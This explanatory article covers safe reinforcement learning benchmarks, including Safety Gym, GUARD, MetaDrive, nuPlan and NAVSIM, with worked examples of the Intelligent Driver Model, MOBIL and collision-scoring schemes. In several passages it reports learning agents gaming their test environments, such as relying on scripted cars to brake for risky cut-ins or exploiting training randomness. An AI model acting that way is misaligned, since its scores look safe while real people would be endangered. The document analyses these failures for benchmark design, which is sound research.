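# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks with heuristic-controlled agents

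## Learning agents, scripted agents and the safety question

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. Its benchmarks are shared test environments, nearly all simulated, in which researchers can compare training methods on the same tasks. Some of these environments contain other moving agents, which often follow a heuristic, meaning a set of rules or a formula that a programmer wrote by hand. The benchmark then records how often the learning agent collides and how much of its task it completes.

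Suppose a delivery robot carries linen from a store room to the lifts in a hospital basement, sharing the corridors with a dozen older robots. The older robots are scripted agents. Each follows a painted line, stops when something stands within a metre of its front bumper, and moves again when the way is clear. The new robot is the learning agent, which papers on driving call the ego vehicle. It has a policy, usually a neural network, that takes in sensor readings and gives a probability for each possible action. Nobody has programmed its route or its behaviour around the other robots. The robot earns a reward, say one point, for each delivery. An episode is one run of the simulation, perhaps a shift of 1,000 time steps, after which everything returns to a starting position. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return, and training adjusts the network to increase the average return.

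During training, the network starts from random numbers, the robot tries random actions, and the simulator places obstacles at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and the same method can produce quite different robots from different seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots that runs on graphics processors, by training eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five.

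### Reward, cost and budget

The obvious way to make the delivery robot careful is to deduct points for collisions, but it is hard to choose how many. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark of that name, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each crash. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is the most profitable policy, and the car will learn it. If the fine is too severe, the car may never learn to go anywhere. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, points out that a designer who knows what level of safety is acceptable still cannot work out the matching fine before training starts.

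Their remedy is to keep two sets of books. The environment reports a reward for the task and, separately, a cost for unsafe events, and the designer sets a limit on the cost. The formal name for this arrangement is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function and a cost budget *d*. If R(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and C(π) is its expected total cost over an episode, the problem is:

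maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ *d*

Many papers discount rewards and costs so that later ones count for less, but the Safety Gym experiments simply add them up. In those experiments, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit *d* is 25.

Under this budget, a policy that averages 25 unsafe steps per episode counts as safe. So does one that has no unsafe steps in nine episodes and then spends 250 steps of the tenth in contact with something, because the constraint applies to the average. With a cost of 0 or 1, a brush against a trolley counts the same as a hard impact of equal duration. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes stricter constraints that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles, and notes that these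 are hard to learn and often need an external filter that overrides the agent's actions. Researchers also disagree on what safety means. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects definitions that include never entering a state that a human has labelled unsafe and never making a mistake that the agent cannot undo. The budget on expected cost is the most common choice in practice, and "safe" in a benchmark table usually means only that a policy's average cost stayed within that budget.

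Critics object that even with a separate cost function, someone must still define harm and may get it wrong. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions need careful design, but they argue that the separation has benefits. A rule against striking people applies to any job the robot does, whereas a reward for delivering linen is of little use for other jobs. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the rule separate, but a policy trained under the rule in one building may still break it in another.

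The standard method for staying within the budget is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used training algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The Lagrangian part gives cost a weight, λ, so that at any moment the agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. The designer sets the budget, *d*, and the program adjusts λ. After each batch of episodes, it changes λ by a fraction η of the difference between the average cost per episode and the budget, never letting λ fall below zero: new λ = max(0, λ + η(average cost − *d*)). Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01, and the delivery robot has been averaging a cost of 40. λ rises by 0.15, so collisions are penalized more heavily. If the average later drops to 10, λ falls by the same amount, and the robot can hurry a little more. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the same rule, but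 passes the difference through a standard optimiser that rescales the step.

A benchmark has to report both reward and cost, or combine them in some defensible way, because an agent can stay within its cost limit without doing its task. A robot that never leaves its charging dock, for example, has a cost of zero. In the CRAX comparison, PPO-Lagrangian was the only method to meet the cost limit on every task at the two harder levels of difficulty, but it did not earn the highest reward among the safe methods on any of those tasks.

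### Safe while learning, safe once trained

A robot that finishes its training within budget may have hit many things earlier in training, partly because of how the penalty weight λ is adjusted. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that λ works like a controller that responds only to accumulated error. The cost has to run over budget for some time before λ is high enough to matter, and λ then stays high after the cost has come down, which causes overshoot and oscillation. Their fix adds two terms to λ, one for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing. Tomilin and colleagues compared the two methods on the easiest level of CRAX, and the modified method exceeded the budget by less on every task where either method exceeded it.

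Tables of final scores do not show whether a method exceeded its cost budget during training. On one CRAX task, in which a simulated humanoid must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, four constrained methods all ended within budget, but three had exceeded it during training. One of the three ran over by more than the whole budget on average. To capture such differences, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its total number of steps. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run that kept to the budget on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings between very high and very low can have the same rate as one whose cost is steady.

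The training record matters more when the agent trains in the real world. If the delivery robot learns entirely in simulation and its policy is then frozen, the hospital should care about the finished policy rather than the simulated collisions that produced it. But a robot that keeps learning in the hospital's corridors can hit real people and equipment while it trains. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent unsure how its surroundings will respond is experimenting with every action it takes. PPO-family methods are at a particular disadvantage here because they learn from fresh experience and soon discard it. Ray and colleagues note that such methods must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

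### Two early benchmarks

DeepMind released the first well-known suite of safety tests for learning agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) contains a set of worlds no larger than ten cells by ten, each illustrating a different safety problem. In one, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island. Both learning methods tested found the way to the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process.

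Another of the worlds already includes scripted agents. The learning agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. A friend places the reward in the green room, a foe places it in the red room, and in the white room it is placed at random. The friend and foe use the same formula to predict the agent's next choice from its past choices, giving recent ones more weight. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent seems likely to open, and the foe puts it in the other. The best policy is therefore to pick one box and stick with it in the green room, and to choose at random in the red room. An agent that uses the green-room policy in the red room will open an empty box almost every time.

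Leike and colleagues trained their agents on each room separately, so their scores do not measure that failure directly, but they did find something close to it. In the foe's room, one of the two methods, Rainbow, followed a policy of walking into a wall and waiting for the random moves injected by its training schedule to push it left or right. This source of randomness worked reasonably well until the schedule cut the random moves to 1%, so the score had depended on a temporary feature of the training set-up.

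The gridworlds had a hidden performance function that combined task and safety in one number, so an agent that did nothing, and harmed nothing, could score below one that reached the goal unsafely. Safety Gym, released in 2019, has 18 constrained environments with simulated physics, in which one of three robots must reach goals, press buttons or push a box. At every step, the environment returns a safety cost separate from the task reward. Later suites, including CRAX, kept that design. Safety Gym also came with published results for several training methods, which much later work uses as a baseline.

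### Four kinds of surroundings

Most hazards in Safety Gym are static, meaning that they stay in place or move only when pushed. They include marked danger zones on the floor, fragile vases and pillars. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of each episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route, but it does not have to predict how these hazards will move. A few of the environments add "gremlins", simple moving objects whose path the robot must avoid, which makes timing matter. Avoiding them still does not involve the mutual adjustment that two robots need when they meet in a corridor.

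Driving research has gone further with moving surroundings, partly because it has recordings of real traffic. In log replay, the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the learning agent does, even though those movements were responses to a different driver. *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025) calls the resulting evaluations unrealistic for this reason. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *AETHER*. They reconstructed recorded street scenes and ran four planners (the programs that choose the test vehicle's path) through them twice, once with log replay and once with cars that brake when something blocks their way. Over 656 paired episodes, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 with log replay to 9 with braking cars. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end crashes, in which a replayed car drove into a test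 vehicle that had left the recorded path. Collisions that were the planner's fault went from 113 to 139, a difference within statistical error.

So log replay produced many crashes that reveal little about the planner. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but still tests with log replay, on the grounds that a test with reactive cars measures the traffic model along with the vehicle under test. Replay has the advantage of giving every laboratory the same traffic, which makes results reproducible, but the replayed cars cannot brake in response to the vehicle under test.

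Scripted reactive agents respond by following a rule. In driving simulators, this is usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. The older robots in the hospital basement are also scripted reactive agents. These agents take little compute, and anyone can read the rule and see why a car stopped, but they are more orderly than people. The fourth option is to use learned traffic agents, which are vehicles driven by a model trained on recorded traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) rebuilds an established driving benchmark, nuPlan, with learned agents in place of the IDM ones. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner among recorded, IDM and learned traffic in turn, and argues that the learned kind behaves more like human drivers. Learned agents may be less reliable in the odd situations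 that a new planner creates, because their training data may hold few examples of such situations.

After a few million simulated steps among machines that always stop at one metre, the delivery robot may well learn to cut across in front of them. Because they brake, it avoids collisions and delivers the linen early, so its reward and cost both look excellent. But a nurse pushing a bed round the corner does not brake at one metre. The designer could not have seen this danger in the reward, the cost or the budget, because all three describe only what happened among the simulated agents.

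Li and colleagues offer one early indication of whether real benchmarks suffer from this, and how badly. When they replaced their own traffic with a handful of IDM cars, about half of the episodes changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse, and the score of one planner, UniAD, rose from 0.44 to 0.59 although the planner was unchanged. The swap altered the number of cars as well as their behaviour, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the IDM rules. They also did not test whether their own reactive traffic matches real driving. Still, a score that changes this much with the surrounding traffic partly measures that traffic, and it is unclear how safe a planner that scores well among scripted agents would be among other agents.

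## How the scripted agents are programmed

Some programs in these benchmarks are simpler than the stop-at-one-metre rule of the older hospital robots, and others are more elaborate. Some moving objects take in no information and follow the same path whatever is around them. Others calculate a new acceleration at every time step from the speeds and positions of the vehicles around them. A learning agent can only learn to deal with the behaviour that these programs produce.

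### Objects that follow a fixed pattern

The gremlins in Safety Gym are about the simplest possible moving hazards. Ray and colleagues put them only in the button-pressing tasks, which make up six of the 18 constrained environments.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updates and extends Safety Gym and keeps its gremlins. Its *Objects* documentation page describes a class of objects that move by themselves in a set pattern, though a physical collision can alter their motion. The robot can therefore knock such an object off course, but the object will not swerve or slow down to avoid the robot.

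These objects are still a problem for the learning agent. In Safety-Gymnasium, the robot detects them with a simulated lidar, which gives a distance reading for each direction. One set of readings does not include speeds, so a policy that uses only the latest set cannot tell whether an object is approaching or retreating.

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) takes a similar approach with a different physics engine. Researchers choose the type and number of obstacles, which move in predefined patterns. Like Safety Gym, the simulator shuffles the layout between episodes, but the robot can still learn the movement patterns if they stay the same.

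In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) criticise the camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium because every hazard either stays still or follows a predetermined trajectory. Their benchmark uses the engine of the video game Doom. In one task, neutral creatures roam the area sporadically, and the agent has to shoot explosive barrels when no creature is close to the blast. Irregular movement makes memorised timing less useful, but creatures can move irregularly without responding to the agent.

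Fixed patterns have an advantage over more responsive scripts: a gremlin never gives way, so the learning agent cannot come to depend on it doing so.

### Ghosts that follow the robot

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, built on Safety Gym and added hazards called ghosts, which move towards the robot. A ghost is a circle on the ground, or a floating sphere in the three-dimensional version. Its program uses the exact positions of the ghost, the robot and the centre of the arena, and applies one of three rules:

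- If the ghost is farther than a distance r0 from the centre, it moves back towards the centre.
- If it is within r0 of the centre and farther than r1 from the robot, it moves towards the robot.
- If it is within r0 of the centre and no farther than r1 from the robot, it stops.

The designer chooses r0, r1 and the constants that determine speed. In the published formula, the ghost's velocity is a constant multiplied by the whole distance to its target, so the ghost slows down as it gets closer. Suppose the constant is 0.1 per second, r1 is half a metre, and the robot is standing still 3 metres away. The ghost starts at 0.3 m/s and stops half a metre from the robot after about 18 seconds.

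Zhao and colleagues call this movement adversarial, and it responds to the robot, unlike a gremlin's. But the third rule makes the ghost a fairly gentle adversary. If r1 is larger than the distance at which the two would touch, a ghost inside the arena makes contact only if the robot drives into it. If r1 is zero, the ghost keeps closing in and eventually overlaps the robot, even if the robot stands still.

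GUARD also has scripted agents that the robot is supposed to approach. In its "chase" task, targets move away when the robot comes within r1 and otherwise stay where they are, unless they have strayed too far from the centre. The formula again multiplies a constant by the distance to the robot so, taken literally, a target flees more slowly as the robot gets closer. A robot that learns to catch these targets may be relying on this slowdown, which few real fleeing targets would show.

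### The Intelligent Driver Model

Cars on a road need a smoother rule than "stop within a metre". Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model in 2000 to simulate motorway and city traffic, and it has become a common choice for the surrounding cars in driving benchmarks. The formula is:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)^2]

with s* = s0 + vT + v·dv / (2·sqrt(ab))

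The symbols fall into two groups. Three of them describe the present situation:

- v is the car's speed.
- s is the gap to the car ahead, from bumper to bumper.
- dv is the car's speed minus the speed of the car ahead, so it is positive when the gap is closing.

The designer sets the other five, which together describe a style of driving:

- v0 is the speed the car would reach on an empty road.
- a is its maximum acceleration.
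- b is its comfortable braking rate, written as a positive number.
- s0 is the smallest gap it keeps in stationary traffic.
- T is the time headway, the number of seconds it aims to stay behind the car ahead.

The remaining quantity, s*, is the gap the car aims for at that moment. It is the standstill gap, plus the distance the car covers in T seconds, plus an extra margin if it is catching up with the car ahead.

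On an empty road, s is very large and the last term in the brackets disappears. The car then accelerates from a standstill at nearly its maximum rate, a, and more gently as it approaches v0. When there is a car ahead, the last term depends on the ratio of the target gap to the actual gap, s*/s. If the actual gap is half the target, s*/s is 2 and its square is 4, which is enough to make the car brake firmly.

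For example, suppose a scripted car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with v0 = 20 m/s, a = 1 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s², s0 = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. The car ahead is 100 metres away and moving at the same speed, so dv is zero and the target gap is 2 + 22.5 = 24.5 metres. The speed term is (15/20)^4, or 0.32, and the gap term is (24.5/100)^2, or 0.06. The scripted car accelerates at about 0.62 m/s².

Now another car, travelling at 10 m/s, moves into the lane 20 metres ahead. The scripted car is closing on it at 5 m/s, which adds 30.6 metres to the target gap and brings it to 55.1 metres. The gap term rises to (55.1/20)^2, or about 7.6. The acceleration becomes 1 − 0.32 − 7.6, so the scripted car makes an emergency stop, braking at about 6.9 m/s², more than four times the rate the designer specified as comfortable.

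The scripted car did not respond to the slower car until the lane change, because its formula has no input for vehicles in other lanes. Even if the slower car had been drifting towards the lane marking for three seconds with its indicator on, the formula would still have given 0.62 m/s². Many human drivers would have eased off earlier.

The scripted car also brakes much harder than the situation requires. If the slower car holds its speed, a steady deceleration of 0.7 m/s² is enough to match speeds before the gap shrinks to 2 metres. The scripted car brakes about ten times as hard because its formula is designed to restore a comfortable gap as well as avoid a collision. The braking eases as the two speeds converge, and the scripted car eventually settles about 17.6 metres behind the slower one. A learning agent that cuts in on such a car therefore triggers late but very strong braking.

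### Changing lanes

The IDM controls only speed, so a scripted car that changes lanes needs another rule. A widely used one is MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"). In *MetaDrive*, a driving simulator for reinforcement learning (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), rule-based cars cruise, change lanes and make emergency stops. Their driving models include the IDM and a "mobile policy", evidently MOBIL.

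MOBIL uses a car-following formula such as the IDM to predict what would happen if the car changed lanes now. It calculates accelerations before and after the move for three vehicles: the car itself, the car that would be behind it in the new lane, and the car behind it in the old lane. The move has to pass a safety test and an incentive test.

For the safety test, the new follower must not have to brake harder than a fixed limit, say 4 m/s². The incentive test weighs the car's own gain against the effect on the others:

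own gain + p × (new follower's change + old follower's change) > threshold

Each gain or change is the acceleration after the move minus the acceleration before it. The politeness factor, p, is the weight given to the neighbours' changes in acceleration, so p = 0 ignores them and p = 1 counts them as much as the car's own gain. The threshold prevents cars from switching lanes for trivial gains.

Suppose the scripted car from the earlier example is travelling at 15 m/s, 25 metres behind a car at the same speed. The IDM gives it an acceleration of −0.28 m/s². In the next lane, the nearest car ahead is 100 metres away, also at 15 m/s, so moving over would raise the acceleration to 0.62 m/s², a gain of 0.90. A car 40 metres behind in the new lane would lose about 0.35, and no car is behind in the old lane. With p = 0.5, the total is 0.90 − 0.17, or 0.73 m/s². If the threshold is 0.1, the car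 changes lanes.

Because of the safety test, a MOBIL driver with a limit of 4 m/s² would never attempt the cut-in described earlier, which forced the car behind to brake at 6.9 m/s². The learning agent can cut in on scripted cars this way, but they will not do the same to it. If it trains only in such traffic, it may get very little practice at being cut off.

### Starting from recorded traffic

MetaDrive can generate its roads and traffic from scratch, while nuPlan starts from real scenes. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes 1,282 hours of driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The surrounding vehicles can either repeat their recorded movements or follow the IDM.

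In the IDM version, each vehicle takes its initial position, heading and speed from the start of the recorded scene, but the recording does not control it after that. The vehicle follows the centre line of its lane on the map, and the IDM sets its speed based on the vehicle under test and the other scripted vehicles. Karnchanachari and colleagues say that this reduces false collisions and allows scenes to run for longer. The comparison of replayed and braking cars in AETHER supports the point about collisions.

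The traffic therefore starts out realistic, but the driving then becomes rather uniform. The recordings include double parking in Boston and crowded pick-up points outside casinos in Las Vegas. Under the IDM formula, a car stops only for an obstacle ahead. A simulator can make the car wait at a red light by treating the stop line as a stationary vehicle, but the formula has no term for a driver who wants to let out a passenger. It also doesn't cover sideways movement, and Karnchanachari and colleagues describe no lane-change rule for their scripted vehicles.

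Pedestrians and cyclists in nuPlan repeat their recorded movements even when the vehicles follow the IDM. The designers chose this because these road users are "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The IDM works for cars partly because cars mostly follow one another in lanes. A pedestrian has no lane or leader to follow, and may stop halfway across the road or turn back.

Replaying recorded pedestrians alongside IDM-controlled cars is defensible, because a poor model of pedestrians could do more harm than replay. If scripted pedestrians always stopped for cars, a learning agent could learn that it never had to stop for them. But the mixture produces some odd scenes. For example, a pedestrian in the recording might have crossed the road just after a car passed. In the simulation, the IDM version of that car may have braked for the test vehicle and stopped on the crossing, but the pedestrian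 will still walk out at the recorded time.

### How designers set the difficulty

The most obvious way to make an environment harder is to add more objects. Safety Gym has three levels for each combination of robot and task: no hazards, some hazards, and a dense layout. MetaDrive scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles on the road for its safety tasks, and sets the difficulty by their density.

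Moving hazards can be harder to avoid than the same number of stationary ones. Zhao and colleagues trained robots among eight stationary hazards and among eight ghosts, counting cost by the same rule in both cases. A training method with no safety constraint accumulated more cost among the ghosts for every type of robot, although each result averages only two seeds, so the size of each increase is uncertain. Designers can also change the ghosts' speed or the distance at which they start to follow.

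For IDM traffic, the driving parameters matter as much as the number of cars. Only the time headway, T, varies in the table below; the other values are those from the example, and cars are taken to be 5 metres long. The middle columns describe steady traffic at 15 m/s, and the last column gives the initial braking when a car at 10 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead.

| Time headway | Gap between cars | Cars per km of lane | Braking after the cut-in |
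|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 16.9 m | 46 | 4.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 29.6 m | 29 | 6.9 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 47.8 m | 19 | 11.6 m/s² |

Traffic with a short headway is harder for the learning agent because the gaps are smaller, so merging takes more precision, and because the car behind brakes less sharply when the agent cuts in. Cautious drivers leave more room and brake harder. Ordinary tyres cannot achieve braking of 11.6 m/s², and the formula sets no upper limit on braking, so the simulator has to impose one.

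Adding cars can also slow traffic. If a designer keeps T at 1.5 seconds but puts 45 cars in each kilometre of lane, the cars can no longer travel at 15 m/s and still keep their distance, so steady traffic slows to about 10 m/s. In denser traffic, the learning agent will usually have more encounters, but each may be less dangerous because the cars are slower, so difficulty may not rise in proportion to the number of vehicles.

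MetaDrive has two traffic modes for its generated roads. In "respawn" mode, cars start driving as soon as they appear, and any car that finishes its trip moves to a free starting point elsewhere, which maintains traffic density. In "trigger" mode, cars wait at their starting points until the learning agent enters a particular zone, such as an intersection.

Trigger mode avoids wasting simulated time on empty intersections, because the agent meets traffic whenever it arrives. However, an agent trained this way could learn to expect cars at an intersection to start from rest as it enters, and then misjudge real traffic that is already crossing at speed. MetaDrive users can also set or randomise vehicle types, starting points, destinations, and whether drivers are aggressive or conservative.

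### Why designers use scripts

Scripts take little computation to run. The IDM needs only a few arithmetic operations per car and no training data. Li and colleagues report that MetaDrive runs at 300 frames per second on a standard PC with one learning agent and ten rule-based cars, and at 60 frames per second with 40 learning agents. Adjusted for the number of vehicles in each scene, those rates are 3,300 and 2,400 vehicle updates per second. The learning agents also need detailed sensor readings, which scripted cars can largely do without. Scripts therefore save a modest amount of computation compared with small neural networks, and should save more compared with the bigger models that researchers train on recorded traffic.

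Scripts are also easy to reproduce. Another laboratory can rebuild an IDM car from one formula and five numbers, whereas rebuilding a learned traffic agent takes the original network, or the data and code that produced it. If the seed and the learning agent's actions are the same, the traffic will be too. This works only if researchers publish the five numbers, because cars described only as "IDM traffic" could brake at 4 m/s² or at nearly 12 m/s² in response to the same cut-in, as the table shows.

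Log replay is still more repeatable because it shows every policy the same traffic. With reactive traffic, two policies start from the same scene, but if only one brakes early, the cars behind them behave differently from then on. A collision 20 seconds later in one run may not happen in the other.

Perhaps the best argument for scripts is that a researcher can trace a failure to its cause. If a scripted car hits the learning agent after the cut-in, the researcher can break down the scripted car's target gap of 55.1 metres: 2 metres of standstill distance, 22.5 metres of headway, and 30.6 metres because the car was catching up. The log will also show when the script began treating the learning agent as the car ahead and how hard the scripted car then braked, so the researcher can work out whether any braking could have prevented the collision. The researcher could not get such a breakdown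 from the weights of a neural network trained on recorded traffic.

### What the rules leave out

Scripts are transparent, so their weaknesses are easy to find. The IDM uses the car's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the difference between their speeds. It has no input for indicators, brake lights further up the road, or a car edging over from the next lane. MOBIL adds the neighbouring vehicles, but only to decide whether the scripted car should change lanes.

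Within this narrow field of view, the scripted car receives the exact gap and speed difference from the simulator, and the basic formula has no reaction time. Suppose the learning agent, travelling at 10 m/s, pulls in 5 metres ahead of the scripted car, which is travelling at 15 m/s. With braking limited to a realistic 8 m/s², the scripted car slows to the agent's speed after closing the gap by about 1.6 metres, avoiding a collision. A human driver who took one second to react would close the whole 5 metres before braking and hit the agent. The simulator would therefore record a cost of zero for a manoeuvre that would cause a crash with an ordinary driver.

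The learning agent can come to depend on the scripted agents to avoid collisions, like a delivery robot that cuts in front of older machines. Increasing PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight on collisions does not help, because there are no collisions to penalize. This incentive is visible in the formula, and researchers have also measured how policies perform when other kinds of agents replace the scripted ones.

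Designers can add variety by giving each car different parameters, as MetaDrive allows. Drawing T at random between 0.8 and 2.5 seconds produces drivers who keep different distances and brake with different force, and an agent that relies on one exact response will do worse. But they all still notice the car ahead instantly and give way to it. Changing the parameters does not produce a driver who is looking at a phone or who speeds up to close the gap.

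A designer can also make scripted drivers less careful, for example by delaying an IDM car's reaction by a second, making it miss a lane change occasionally, or raising MOBIL's safety limit so that some drivers cut in. MetaDrive can also mix in cars driven by a trained neural policy. Each addition brings new choices, such as how often drivers fail to look and how long they take to react. These numbers should come from data on real drivers where possible, because guesses can make the traffic more dangerous without making it more realistic.

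## Ways to score collisions and completed tasks together

A benchmark has to combine collisions and completed tasks because a robot can avoid collisions by staying on its dock, while one that never slows down for anyone may make the most deliveries. How the benchmark combines the two measures can determine which policy ranks first.

Suppose the hospital tests three policies for its delivery robot, each for many hours in the same simulated basement. Policy A stays on the dock, so it averages 0 deliveries and 0 collisions per hour. Policy B averages 40 deliveries and 1 collision per hour, and policy C averages 100 deliveries and 4 collisions. The table shows the hourly scores if each delivery adds one point and each collision subtracts a fixed number of points.

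| Penalty per collision | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | −20 |
| 50 | 0 | −10 | −100 |

Policy C scores highest with a collision penalty of 10, B and C tie at 20, and B scores highest at 30. Above 40, the penalty for B's single collision exceeds the value of all its deliveries, so the best policy is to stay on the dock. The hospital could instead set a limit of one collision per hour and choose the policy that makes the most deliveries within it, which is B. If the hospital chose the policy with the fewest collisions, it would choose A.

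### Fixed penalties and cost budgets

A fixed penalty gives each policy a single score, which doesn't show how many deliveries and collisions produced it. With a penalty of 20, B and C have the same score although C has four times as many collisions. The penalty also sets how many deliveries offset one collision, and that number is hard to choose. Publishing both counts next to the score solves much of this problem, because readers can then apply their own penalty.

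A cost budget removes the need to decide how many completed tasks make up for a collision. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first checks which methods meet the cost limit on Safety-Gymnasium, then compares reward among those that do. Ji and colleagues divide each method's cost by the limit, so a value above 1 means the method exceeded it.

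A budget's weakness is that it reduces safety to pass or fail. Policies with 0.1 and 0.99 collisions per hour both pass a budget of one, while a policy with 1.01 fails however many deliveries it makes. In short tests, the result also depends partly on luck. If B's collisions happen at random, B will have two or more in about 26% of one-hour tests and will therefore fail a budget that it meets in the long run.

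The rules of the episode can also make a method appear to control cost well. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library of safe training methods, includes some that end the episode when the cost passes the limit. A few of these have a reported cost of exactly 25.00, the limit, because the episode stopped there.

### Setting the score to zero after a collision

Another option is to score an episode zero if the agent collides, no matter how many tasks it completes. An episode with one collision then scores the same as an episode with five.

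How strict this rule is depends on the length of the episode. If collisions happen at random and deliveries arrive at a steady pace, B finishes 37% of hour-long episodes without a collision and C finishes only 2%. B then averages 14.7 credited deliveries per hour and C averages 1.8, so B scores higher. In six-minute episodes, B finishes 90% without a collision and C finishes 67%, which gives B about 36 credited deliveries per hour and C about 67. C now scores higher, although the policies' behaviour and the rule are the same. The two policies tie when episodes last about 18 minutes.

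Short episodes limit how much completed work a single collision can erase from the score. This matters for driving benchmarks, where test scenes often last only a few seconds.

### Counting episodes that are both safe and successful

A benchmark can also report the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task without a collision. Policy A rightly scores zero on this measure.

Separate success and safety rates don't determine the share of episodes that are both successful and safe. If half the episodes are successful and half are safe, anywhere from 0 to 50% could be both. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured all three figures for robot arms controlled by language models. Each task had one obstacle, and an episode counted as unsafe if the obstacle moved by more than 1 mm. In scenes with the obstacle on the arm's natural path, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without added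 tools avoided the obstacle in 74.4% of episodes, completed the task in 31.9%, and did both in 31.3%. So in 43.1% of episodes, it avoided the obstacle but did not complete the task. Xu and colleagues attribute the high avoidance rate to episodes that failed before the arm reached the obstacle.

The same model showed the opposite pattern when it had a library of stored skills and the obstacle was close to the target object. It completed 56.9% of the tasks but avoided the obstacle in only 19.4% of episodes, and it did both in 11.9%. Without the skills, the model had completed 36.9% of the same tasks, so a benchmark that reported only task success would have recorded an improvement.

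The combined share ignores how badly an episode fails. Moving a mug by 2 mm counts the same as smashing it, and an arm that stops safely without finishing the task scores no better than one that knocks over the obstacle. The score also depends on how success is defined. In a six-minute episode, B makes four deliveries and C makes ten. B leads C by 90% to 67% if success means at least one delivery, but B scores 0% if it means at least five.

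Some benchmarks report a stricter and a more lenient measure together. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the two measures used in Bench2Drive, a driving benchmark. The success rate counts only trips that reach the destination in time with no traffic violation, while the driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations, so an imperfect trip can still receive a partial score.

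### Plotting the trade-off curve

The most complete option is to plot completed tasks against collisions for many policies or many settings of one training method. On such a plot, A is at 0 collisions and 0 deliveries, B is at 1 and 40, and C is at 4 and 100. The line from A to B rises by 40 deliveries per collision, and the line from B to C rises by 20. These slopes are the penalties, in deliveries per collision, at which the highest-scoring policy changes. C scores highest when the penalty is below 20, B when it is between 20 and 40, and A when it is above 40.

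A collision budget can select a policy that no fixed penalty would. Suppose a policy D makes 50 deliveries per hour with 2 collisions. D beats B only if the penalty is below 10, and it beats C only if the penalty is above 25, so no fixed penalty can make D the winner. With a budget of two collisions per hour, D wins because it beats both A and B, and C is over the limit. On the plot, D lies below the straight line from B to C, and a fixed penalty never selects a point below such a line.

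Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, plotted the reward of 17 trained policies on a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task against their average cost in the worst tenth of episodes. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, the reward approached zero, but the cost of those worst episodes stayed above about 130, when the budget was 25. The plot shows that none of the tested settings gave an acceptable result, which testing only one setting could not have shown.

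Plotting collisions against completed tasks can take a lot of compute, because each point may need its own training run. If the curves for two methods cross, the reader still has to decide how many collisions to tolerate. And if each point is an average, the plot doesn't show differences between episodes.

### NAVSIM's formula and the stationary car

Two related driving benchmarks show how these choices work in detail. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test in which a planner proposes a four-second path and the simulator moves the test car along it among recorded traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the parts of the score and their weights:

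score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC, for collisions, is 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC, for the drivable area, is 0 if any corner of the car leaves that area and 1 otherwise.
- EP, for progress, is the distance covered along the route divided by an estimate of the farthest the car could safely have gone. It ranges from 0 to 1.
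- TTC, for time to collision, is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision at its current speed and heading, and 0 otherwise.
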